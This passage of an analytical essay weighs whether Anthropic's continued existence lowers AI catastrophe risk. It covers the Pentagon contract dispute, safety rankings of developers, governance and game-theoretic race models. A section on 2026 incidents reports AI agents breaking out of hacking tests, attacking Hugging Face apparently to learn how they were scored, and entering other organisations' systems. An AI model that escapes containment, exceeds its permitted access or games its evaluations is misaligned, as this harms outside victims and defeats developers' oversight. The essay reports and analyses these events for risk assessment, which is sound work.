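They know even less about the others. On 1 May the Department announced classified agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In July Warren complained that the Department had disclosed almost nothing about the terms beyond "lawful operational use", and asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model.

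The customer chose these replacements, and it wanted suppliers that would accept its terms. Whenever a developer refuses a task on principle, the customer will look for someone else who will accept it, so we can reasonably expect a less restrictive replacement for that task. We can infer much less from this about who would gain if the developer closed altogether, since its staff and most of its customers would choose where to go for other reasons.

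The new contracts came quickly, but moving the work took longer. Emil Michael, the Department's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of its classified work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said military users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. He was also one of the officials fighting Anthropic in court, so his comparison is not independent. For part of those six months, replacement was only partial, and the military kept using Claude in operations against Iran.

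Michael also said that depending on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The Department has therefore gone from relying mainly on Anthropic to having eight approved suppliers, and Anthropic could not easily regain its bargaining power even if it came back.

#### What it cost, and where it stands

The contract was worth at most $200 million, about a quarter of one per cent of what Anthropic later raised on the stock market. The wider damage is harder to measure. Anthropic gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It now says it has lost billions in business, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports, but this is its own estimate and no court has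 assessed it. In March, Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected, though Anthropic then had more reason to reassure customers than to persuade a court.

Retaliation threatened the company much more than the lost contract did. The California court found that the government's actions had threatened to cripple Anthropic, and in August it ruled that those actions unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Its order blocks the broad ban on contractors.

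But the Department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the first law concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the second covers manipulation by "any person". The majority did not question Anthropic's motives, but thought the Department could reasonably fear that a company which trains restrictions into its model might stop the model from doing authorised military work. The ruling could discourage any developer from building its own limits into a model it wants to sell to the military, which would make careful replacements scarcer too.

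The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but the appeals ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

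Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, in remarks that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reprinted. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in the California court's account, which neither side had disputed.

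Only some of Anthropic's political influence passed to its rivals. OpenAI expected to join a Department working group on AI with other developers. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several technology trade associations and a group of retired senior officers. The California court also noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws.

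Anthropic refused a powerful customer and remained at the frontier, which weakens any developer's claim that a single refusal would put it out of business. But Anthropic had other sources of revenue, and a judge blocked the most dangerous part of the retaliation. A smaller company with one dominant customer might not have survived until August.

It's less clear what the refusal achieved. If one of the eight suppliers now does what Anthropic wouldn't, Anthropic was fully replaced on the two points that mattered most. If OpenAI's limits hold, and if the publicity around Anthropic's refusal helped OpenAI get them, the refusal changed what the Department could do even though Anthropic lost the work. Seeing the undisclosed contracts would resolve much of the uncertainty.

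### A crowded frontier

The Department could replace Anthropic because several companies sell models of roughly the same quality. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the developer with the most capable model changed 17 times, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. Michael told reporters that the leader changes every month, "maybe every week".

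The count has limits. It relies on models that outsiders can test, so it misses a developer that has a better model but hasn't released it. A few companies can also trade the lead many times while everyone else stays well behind.

Developers behind the leaders are close enough to matter. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Both estimates are old for this industry, and the gap varies with the test. Followers can also study the leaders' published methods and train on their models' answers, so if the leaders stopped, followers would probably need longer than three or seven months to cover the same ground.

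Defenders of the survival argument can point to this crowding, since it means one developer's exit would do little to slow progress. That holds even for the leader, because another developer would probably have overtaken it within a couple of months anyway.

But crowding also weakens the claim that the firm's exit would hand power to someone worse. The next leader would have only a seven-week lead, with several competitors close behind. Anyone who argues that a worse actor would gain real power has to explain why that lead would last, perhaps because AI will soon speed up AI research enough to make a small lead permanent. That forecast could prove right, but the record of lead changes so far doesn't support it.

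Without Anthropic, a Chinese developer would still have to overtake OpenAI and Google to lead. So the most important comparison is between Anthropic and its American competitors, and it depends on their safety records.

### The industry without Anthropic

Carlsmith prefers the present industry to one without Anthropic, with a caveat about what its staff would be doing instead. How much that caveat matters depends on how one imagines the company being removed.

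Nobody is proposing that Anthropic's staff vanish along with the company, but the easiest way to imagine the field without Anthropic is to remove both. OpenAI, Google and the other developers carry on, while thousands of people, including much of the field's safety talent, are gone. Almost anyone worried about AI would feel worse about that world.

Suppose, more realistically, that Anthropic closes next month. Its computing capacity would go to other AI companies almost at once, and most of its customers would switch to OpenAI or Google. It is harder to predict where its staff would go. Some of the people who build its models would do the same work for a competitor, under that competitor's safeguards instead of Anthropic's. Its safety researchers might also join competitors and improve them from inside, or they might move to non-profits and governments. Those employers can rarely match a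 frontier developer's pay, but researchers who hold Anthropic shares may now be able to afford the move.

Carlsmith's worries about gathering so much talent in one company include groupthink, reluctance to criticise the company, and relying so heavily on one institution. Spreading the same people across several organisations would reduce all three, but it would also break up teams that work well together and cut many people off from the most advanced models. Nobody has shown whether the benefits would outweigh the harms.

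In a third version, Anthropic's founders never leave OpenAI. They might restrain it from inside, or they might lose the same arguments and leave a year later. They would certainly have kept making AI more capable for some of that time. This version can help someone judge the founding of Anthropic, but not the effect of closing it now, because its rivals have already hired, raised money and built data centres.

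The second version is the one to work on for a decision about closing, and people could make it much less speculative by recording where departing Anthropic staff go, with separate records for safety researchers and for those who make models more capable. These would show how many join other frontier developers and how many stop working on frontier AI. People who leave a thriving company are an imperfect guide to what everyone would do if it closed, but a better one than a letter that 700 people signed to have their boss reinstated.

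## Checking whether the firm is safer than its rivals

OpenAI and Google are the developers most likely to replace Anthropic, so the argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than those two. Showing that it is more careful than the worst developer in the field would be easier, but would support the argument much less.

### What would count as evidence

The most decisive evidence would be a catastrophe at one company and none at the others, but people want to judge the companies before that happens. They can assess weaker evidence by asking how much more often a careful company would produce it than a careless one.

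Suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and then learns that it held back a profitable model for more safety work. If 80% of careful companies would do that and only 20% of careless ones, the chance that this company is careful rises from 50% to 80%. Now suppose they learn only that the company has published a safety framework. Perhaps 95% of careful companies would publish one, but so would 80% of careless ones, because customers and regulators like to see them. The chance then rises to just 54%. These percentages are invented, but publishing a framework is weaker evidence of care than holding back a profitable model, because careless companies are more likely to do it.

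Statements of values do even worse on this test. They take almost no effort to write, and a careless company has the same commercial reasons to publish them. A published policy is somewhat better because outsiders can compare it with what the company later does, but the company can rewrite it when it becomes expensive to follow. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

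How often a company's models hurt people or get out of its control is better evidence, although it also reflects luck and how hard anyone looked for problems. Assessments by outsiders whom the company neither chose nor paid are also better evidence, as are safety measures that lost it money. Whether a company keeps a promise is most informative when keeping it has become inconvenient. Likewise, the formal powers of a board or trust mean little until someone has used them against the chief executive's wishes.

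### Two sets of grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest comparison. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, graded the domains they knew about. The experts used absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains.

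*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, is narrower and more detailed. It covers only what twelve companies commit to in their safety frameworks. The researchers drew up 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored every framework on each one from 0% to 100%. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes the decisions, with each of these four areas counting for a quarter of the total. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider". The researchers also published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can see where they disagree.

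| Company | Overall safety practice (0–4.3) | Safety framework (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – |
| G42 | – | 24 |
| Microsoft | – | 18 |
| Amazon | – | 18 |
| NVIDIA | – | 16 |
| Magic | – | 11 |
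| Naver | – | 10 |
| Cohere | – | 8 |

Anthropic comes first in both columns, but only just ahead of OpenAI. The gap is 0.38 points on the institute's scale, about one step in American school grades, and one percentage point on SaferAI's. Google is further back, by 0.65 points and 14 percentage points. Companies such as xAI are much further behind, with xAI trailing Anthropic by two points on the institute's scale. These grades are therefore very reassuring about Anthropic's value if xAI would take its place, but not if OpenAI would.

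Anthropic's lead over OpenAI also shrinks in the areas most closely tied to catastrophic risk. The institute's panel gave both companies a C+ for assessing risks and a D+ for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Going by the letter grades, nearly 60% of Anthropic's lead comes from governance and information sharing, which make a company's systems safer only indirectly. In SaferAI's ratings, OpenAI scores higher on identifying and analysing risks, while Anthropic scores higher on reducing them and on governance. Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies to describe in detail a senior executive responsible for risk.

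Both rankings have limitations. SaferAI puts Meta slightly above Google, while the institute puts Google far above Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made firmer written commitments and that Google's framework uses more discretionary wording. The institute also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it graded frameworks, so their agreement about Anthropic is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42, an Emirati technology company, write the framework that came third. Anthropic's 34% is for the framework it published in May 2025, before it dropped the pause pledge.

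The institute has its own views about policy, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably lose marks on that indicator and still run its laboratory well.

The bigger difficulty is that documents are easier to grade than conduct. A careful company that publishes little will score badly, and a company may score well for ambitious promises that it goes on to break. xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. SaferAI also gives credit for having a commitment rather than for its quality, so a company can get credit for defining a danger threshold that is much too high. The institute's panel had to assume that official reports were truthful, and it couldn't assess what companies rarely disclose,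 such as how much they spend on protecting their models from theft.

Neither score measures the difference between r_O, the risk of catastrophe without the firm, and r_S, the risk with the firm's systems in charge. Nobody knows whether a company that moves from a C to a C+ has cut the risk by 10 percentage points or by 0.1.

### The best of a poor field

A company can be safer than its rivals and still be unsafe. In the worked example, the firm's systems carried a 25% risk of catastrophe, which was five percentage points lower than its rivals' but still higher than any other industry would tolerate in a product.

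The Future of Life Institute's highest overall grade is a C+, and no company scored above a D+ on existential safety. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for the largest risks "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another worried about companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when, for those risks, the differences are marginal. If the second reviewer is right, the survival argument is much weaker, even though every ranking puts Anthropic first.

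AI companies deserve a little leniency for their low scores from SaferAI. The researchers chose a deliberately demanding benchmark, and the companies have had only a few years to develop habits that aviation developed over decades. But the researchers also calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. Anthropic could therefore score well above 34% by copying commitments that other companies have already made.

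Keeping a promise doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. The institute says an interviewer pressed Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the Iran campaign. He said he did not know how the military had used the system. He also said the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic had risked a great deal to defend those lines a few months earlier.

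### The break-ins of 2026

The institute stopped collecting evidence in early June. Over the following months OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission.

OpenAI's case was the larger. Between 11 and 13 July, agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its own investigation on 26 August, which found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

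According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen called on 12 September for OpenAI to withdraw its newest model unless it could guarantee the model's safety. He cited several containment failures that OpenAI itself had reported. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed American government websites.

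Anthropic made its main disclosure on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest in April, according to the Anadolu Agency. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, Reuters reported. It had also told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than of misaligned goals, but later backed away from that explanation. It was right to do so, because a configuration error can explain how a model reached a stranger's computer but not why the model attacked it.

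The number of incidents at Google or Meta would not by itself show whether either company was more careful than its rivals. A company that runs more security tests gives its models more chances to escape, and one that searches its records thoroughly finds more escapes. A developer that did neither would have no incidents on record. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents for a given amount of testing, the harm done, how long each company took to notice, and who noticed first.

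Only some of this is public. OpenAI's incident involved far more agents, and the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own systems were responsible, which reflects badly on OpenAI's monitoring. The public learned of Anthropic's earliest break-in more than three months after it happened, though the dates don't show when Anthropic found out. Both companies reported embarrassing failures and let outsiders learn enough to criticise them. OpenAI looks somewhat worse on scale and detection, but the difference is too uncertain for a confident prediction of how the two would handle much more capable systems.

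The incidents are much better evidence about absolute safety. Two of the companies with the best grades tested models for a dangerous ability and failed to keep the models confined to the tests.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety legislation, listed nine things Anthropic had done that looked to him like what any company in a race would do. He asked, in effect, what kind of company it was. Amodei replied at length, and Mowshowitz published the reply with a summary and his own verdict.

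Four of Calvin's items concern speed. Anthropic has set up a team to design its own chips and signed deals for $500 billion of computing capacity. It spends heavily on computing to accelerate its AI research, and it reports that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development work. Amodei answered that this is ordinary business and that it predated his September essay urging the industry to slow down. These items are weak evidence of how careful Anthropic is compared with its rivals, because a careful company that had decided to stay at the frontier would do the same. They are much more useful for estimating how much Anthropic speeds up everyone else.

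Anthropic's revised safety framework no longer includes its old pledge to pause. The company also has a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin said contains no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when nobody knows which dangers will appear, but a careless company would ask for it too, and outsiders can't hold a company to flexible rules.

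The other three items Calvin listed are things Anthropic said or proposed: its letter to Congress about the break-ins, its comment after AI companies signed a White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place", and its draft federal bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would have overridden parts of state law and that the company promised to revise it after a backlash. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled all three better. According to Mowshowitz, he seemed to regard this as a tolerable rate of error.

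Amodei then gave his own list of choices from the same year that he said had helped safety and hurt the business. The table pairs each with a reason that a company with no special concern for safety might have had for making the same choice.

| What Anthropic did | The cost, as Amodei describes it | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Backed SB 53, a California law on AI transparency and whistleblowers | Political danger when regulation was unpopular | The law binds its large rivals too |
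| Put very strict filters on biological questions | Frustrated scientists, and rivals that advertise looser filters | Fear of blame for an attack |
| Kept its Mythos-class models from general release from February to June | Much of a lead of several months | Fear of lawsuits or government action |
| Called for government power to block model releases | Intense attacks on the company | The call costs little until a law passes |
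| Refused the Department of War's terms | Possible serious damage to the company | Goodwill among staff and customers |
| Supported limits on chip exports to China | Trouble with partners it depends on | The limits hold back Chinese rivals |
| Stopped selling to companies under Chinese control | Significant short-term business | Favour with security officials |
| Published long reports on its models and their risks | A great deal of work | The law requires some disclosure |

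Amodei's list also includes a recent 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost the company a lot and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he suspects that other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

Every item on the list has a second explanation, but so does almost any decision by a large company, so it would be unfair to dismiss the list for that reason. The test is whether a careless company would have made the same decisions for the second reason alone, and in some cases it probably would not have. Amodei says that competitors sometimes sell against Anthropic by pointing to their own looser biological filters, and Anthropic has kept its strict ones anyway. Refusing the Department's terms exposed the company to punishment far out of proportion to the contract.

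The record also supports Amodei on SB 53. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* reported in October 2025 that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill openly, and that a White House adviser had accused it of trying to capture the regulators. But the law put Anthropic at little disadvantage to rivals of its size, since it applies to any company with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

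The Mythos delay is harder to judge. Amodei says it would have been more profitable to release the model to everyone at once. But when Anthropic released a safeguarded successor in June, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. Releasing Mythos without safeguards in February might have hurt the business even more, so the delay may have cost Anthropic less than it appears.

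Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, draws the opposite lesson from the same year. He argues that Anthropic, which presents itself as willing to take costly actions for safety, put its business interests first when it drafted a law. Both readings can be accurate, since a company may accept large costs in decisions it controls and still lobby for rules that suit it.

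Neither list compares Anthropic with any other company, which is a serious gap when assessing whether it is safer than OpenAI. An assessor would need to use the same rules to list the choices OpenAI has made against its commercial interests. That list would include the broad outside testing that the institute's reviewers praised and the pauses in training after the break-ins. Amodei claims that Anthropic is the only frontier company to refuse sales to businesses under Chinese control, and comparisons of that kind are the most useful part of his reply.

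On 30 November he added to his list, saying that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Outsiders have had to take most such statements on trust. That may be changing, because Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its internal tools and systems, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reports. Anthropic can have specified confidential information redacted from what they publish, so how much outsiders learn will depend a good deal on how often it does.

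### An assurance that nobody wrote down

Some people who spoke to Amodei in Anthropic's early years came away believing that the company would not push the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood this to be its policy. The writer Gwern said he got the same impression from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would train powerful models for research but release only second-best ones, and would catch up only after another company had released a better one.

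Anthropic's early conduct was consistent with not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. It held back the first Claude, and Claude 2 was weaker than OpenAI's best model. But in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which by Anthropic's own account pushed the frontier, and its new models now do so routinely.

Some Anthropic employees have since said that the company never explicitly committed to not pushing the frontier, and that this was closer to its strategy at the time. The evidence for a commitment is what people remember from private conversations. The public record doesn't show whether they mistook a plan for a promise, or whether Amodei explained himself badly, changed his mind later, or chose words that would reassure an investor without binding the company.

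Amodei's reply to Calvin somewhat supports the idea that he changed his mind. He described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a responsible company's example raises standards across the industry. He said he had learned repeatedly that this works far better when that company is at the frontier. That is a respectable reason for dropping an earlier policy. But he also said Anthropic had held this strategy for many years. And people who had invested or taken jobs because of the earlier policy could fairly have expected the company to tell them plainly that it had dropped that policy.

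Which of these explanations is right matters less to an outsider than to Moskovitz. Even a rich and well-informed investor with direct access to the chief executive could not reliably learn what Anthropic would do. Private reassurance from the company's leaders, however sincere, should therefore add very little to anyone's confidence that the company will show restraint.

### Who could stop the company

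Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic who collected many of these accounts in November 2025, thinks the problem goes beyond one misunderstanding. He argues that Anthropic's leaders have repeatedly walked back commitments and worked to weaken strong regulation, and that nothing in the company's governance would make them keep a promise when it mattered. He wants its staff to treat it as an ordinary frontier developer, and to either demand much stronger oversight or reconsider working on its models' capabilities.

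Anthropic's main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When the company announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would have no financial stake in Anthropic and would eventually choose a majority of its directors. It also said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

Samin doubts that the Trust has much real power. Anthropic had not published its agreement with investors, and he points out that the agreement might prevent the Trust's directors from dismissing the chief executive. The Trust chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, as one of those directors, and Samin found no sign that he had taken a notable interest in catastrophic risk. Samin also reports that people familiar with the leadership's thinking told him the exact wording of the safety framework had no bearing on the leadership's decisions. This would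 be the most damaging of his charges if true, but his sources are anonymous and nobody outside can check it.

Samin's argument about investors relies partly on a message Amodei sent to staff about raising money from Gulf states. In it, Amodei admitted that investors who might contribute to later rounds could gain some "soft power" over the company. He proposed taking what money Anthropic could get without conditions and holding firm if investors asked for more. Samin doesn't believe Anthropic would hold firm. He thinks the interests of Amazon, a major investor, had already shaped the company's lobbying on an earlier California bill.

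Several readers objected to Samin's case. One thought he had set out to lower trust in Anthropic rather than find out what was happening there, and complained that "untrustworthy" means little unless the critic says compared with whom. This reader, who disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, added that the leaders of AI companies sometimes have to change their minds. Another defender said it would be very hard to keep up a deception in a company full of people who had quit OpenAI in protest. Samin asked his critics to identify specific errors, and another reader agreed with him that guesses about anyone's motives were irrelevant when the company had said one thing and done another.

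Samin measures Anthropic against its own promises, and one can reasonably object that a company can break many promises and still be more careful than a competitor that made none. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, the highest grade in that domain, against a C for OpenAI and a C- for Google DeepMind. But Samin can make his case without showing that Anthropic is worse than its rivals. Anyone who prefers Anthropic's survival is predicting how it will behave with far more powerful systems under far more pressure, and if its promises don't bind it, that prediction rests on the character of a few executives.

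In 2023 OpenAI's board used its clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive, then gave in to threats from staff and investors after five days. The Trust would face the same threats, and since November Anthropic has had public shareholders as well. The trustees could learn something about how well they can withstand such pressure before a crisis by using their smaller powers now. They could start by requesting an outside review of a Risk Report, which they did not do in August.

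## Estimating what the firm's presence does to the race

A frontier developer affects catastrophe risk through its rivals as well as through its own systems. It gives them another competitor to beat, which may make everyone hurry (a in the formula), and sets an example, which may make everyone more careful (b). The worked example put a at two points and b at one, and the firm's whole benefit came to 2.5 points, so an error of a few points in either could reverse the answer.

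Nobody has directly measured how much danger an additional competitor creates or how far one developer's careful practices spread to others. The evidence that competition adds danger comes from mathematical models, an experiment with volunteers, and a dispute about who sped up the development of language models. The evidence that care spreads is a record of which practices other companies adopted and which laws passed, and it is often hard to tell whether one developer's example influenced them.

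### How one more team adds danger

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate and extend it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*.

In the model, several teams compete to build transformative AI first. Each has a capability, c, which measures how quickly it could do so without precautions. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and only its level of safety affects the outcome.

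A team that wins without causing a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad a team thinks losing is compared with a disaster. At e = 0.4, losing is 40% as bad as a disaster, and at e = 1 it is just as bad.

Suppose every team knows every capability, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up has to cut its own to 0.2 to draw level. Winning at that level is worth 0.2 to the runner-up. Losing is also worth 0.2, half of the leader's 0.4 chance of avoiding disaster, so the runner-up gains nothing by cutting further. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own safety enough to win. So the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's safety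 is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the risks in this table, with μ set to 1.

| Number of teams | Risk if losing is half as bad as disaster | Risk if losing is as bad as disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 53% | 75% |
| 4 | 61% | 80% |
| 5 | 67% | 83% |

More teams raise the risk because the top two are likely to be closer together, and a leader with a small lead can't take many precautions without being overtaken. Greater enmity between teams also raises the risk, because it makes the runner-up more willing to take chances.

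Information can raise the risk too. If two teams with e = 1 don't know each other's capability or their own, the risk is 50% instead of 67%. Without this information, a team only slightly improves its chance of winning by making a small cut in safety, but a team that knows the race is close can be sure that a small cut will win it. Frontier developers know a good deal about one another, since each can test what the others release.

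The percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of μ, so they aren't forecasts. The model also leaves out the survival argument's main claim, because no team in it is inherently more careful than another. It covers only the risk that another team adds by entering the race.

One can add a benefit of entry to the model, though. Suppose three teams race with e at 1 and a fourth joins, raising the risk from 75% to 80%. If the newcomer's research reduces how much precautions slow every team, each can be safer at the same speed. Reducing that slowdown by a fifth would bring the risk back to 75%, and halving it would bring the risk down to 61%. In this model, then, a safety-focused entrant can do more good than harm, provided that it shares what it learns and its rivals use it.

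The survival argument may itself increase enmity, because it gives a developer's staff reason to think a rival's victory would be terrible. In a three-team race, the risk of disaster rises from 53% to 75% when teams go from thinking that losing is half as bad as disaster to thinking it is just as bad. OpenAI's charter promise to help a careful rival was a way to reduce enmity.

Bova and colleagues study another way, a windfall clause, under which firms pledge to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. Losing then matters less, because the winner keeps less. If three firms with e at 1 each pledge half the prize to causes they rate fairly highly (they consider a donation 40% as bad as a disaster), the risk falls from 75% to about 61%. The researchers find that firms often gain by joining, especially when the race is most dangerous, but recognise that a firm with that much money and power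 might be able to escape its pledge.

### When cutting corners pays

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race with many rounds, so developers can react to each other. In each round a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. In the version they examine most closely, playing SAFE costs 1, while UNSAFE costs nothing and moves the developer forward 1.5 times as fast. The developers compete for a benefit of 4 in every round, and the first to finish takes a prize of 10,000.

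A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p_r of a setback that destroys everything it has earned. One that plays UNSAFE half the time runs half that risk. If monitors catch a developer playing UNSAFE, it earns nothing for that round. The researchers then simulate a population of developers that tend to imitate whoever earns more.

If the prize is close, the result depends on the danger:

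- When p_r is above about 78%, cutting corners is so dangerous that safe developers do better and others copy them.
- When p_r is between 33% and 78%, all the developers would be better off if all of them were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe.
- When p_r is below 33%, they are unsafe and better off for it.

At the lower boundary, the extra speed exactly offsets the risk, since 1.5 times the speed multiplied by a two-thirds chance of keeping the proceeds equals 1. The upper boundary is much higher because an unsafe developer racing against a safe one takes the entire prize.

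If the prize is far away, most of a developer's income comes from the ordinary rounds, and safe strategies do much better. A developer can therefore also speed up a race by making very powerful AI arrive sooner, or by convincing its rivals that it will arrive sooner, even with a sincere and accurate forecast. Either can move everyone into the conditions where corner-cutting spreads.

The lowest zone is called the "innovation zone", but this does not justify running a 30% risk of catastrophe. Han and colleagues get the same zones when the racers share the setback, but they measure welfare by averaging the developers' payoffs. Someone who would die in the catastrophe and has no share in the prize would set the zone's upper boundary close to zero risk.

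### The race experiment of 2026

Han later helped test a version of this game on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people recruited online played in pairs as rival technology companies. If both played Safe, they earned 1 each, and if both played Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Safe moved a company one step along the track and Unsafe one and a half.

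The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that was further along at the end won 100 points. A winner that had played Unsafe could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds it had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Participants played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their risk tolerance, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices. The findings that drew attention came from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions made after the first round.

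The clearest finding is that people tended to copy their rivals. Among participants who had just played Safe and were level in the race, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%.

The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of playing Unsafe in one of the two full analyses and 27% higher odds in the other. Only the larger figure was statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.048, against 0.113). The two analyses differ only in whether they account for the participant's first move. When a participant had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates instead link being further ahead to slightly more Unsafe play. The researchers caution that these are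 associations, because every choice depends on the whole history of the game.

Even a solid result would be hard to apply to Anthropic. Every participant had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show what happens when a competitor joins or leaves, and estimating *a* requires knowing that. The participants risked only their own winnings, while a frontier developer puts other people at risk. They also had no regulators, reputations or staff who might resign, and they played about nine rounds. The experiment does offer modest support for the idea that developers copy what their rivals have just done. That would make a careful firm's shortcuts more harmful than they look, and its restraint more useful, since participants were more likely to return to Safe when their rival had played Safe.

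### Racing between countries and between companies

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that it isn't in a country's own interest to try to build artificial general intelligence before its rivals. They are thinking mainly of the United States. They use "racing" to mean letting the goal of getting there first drive most of what a country does about AI.

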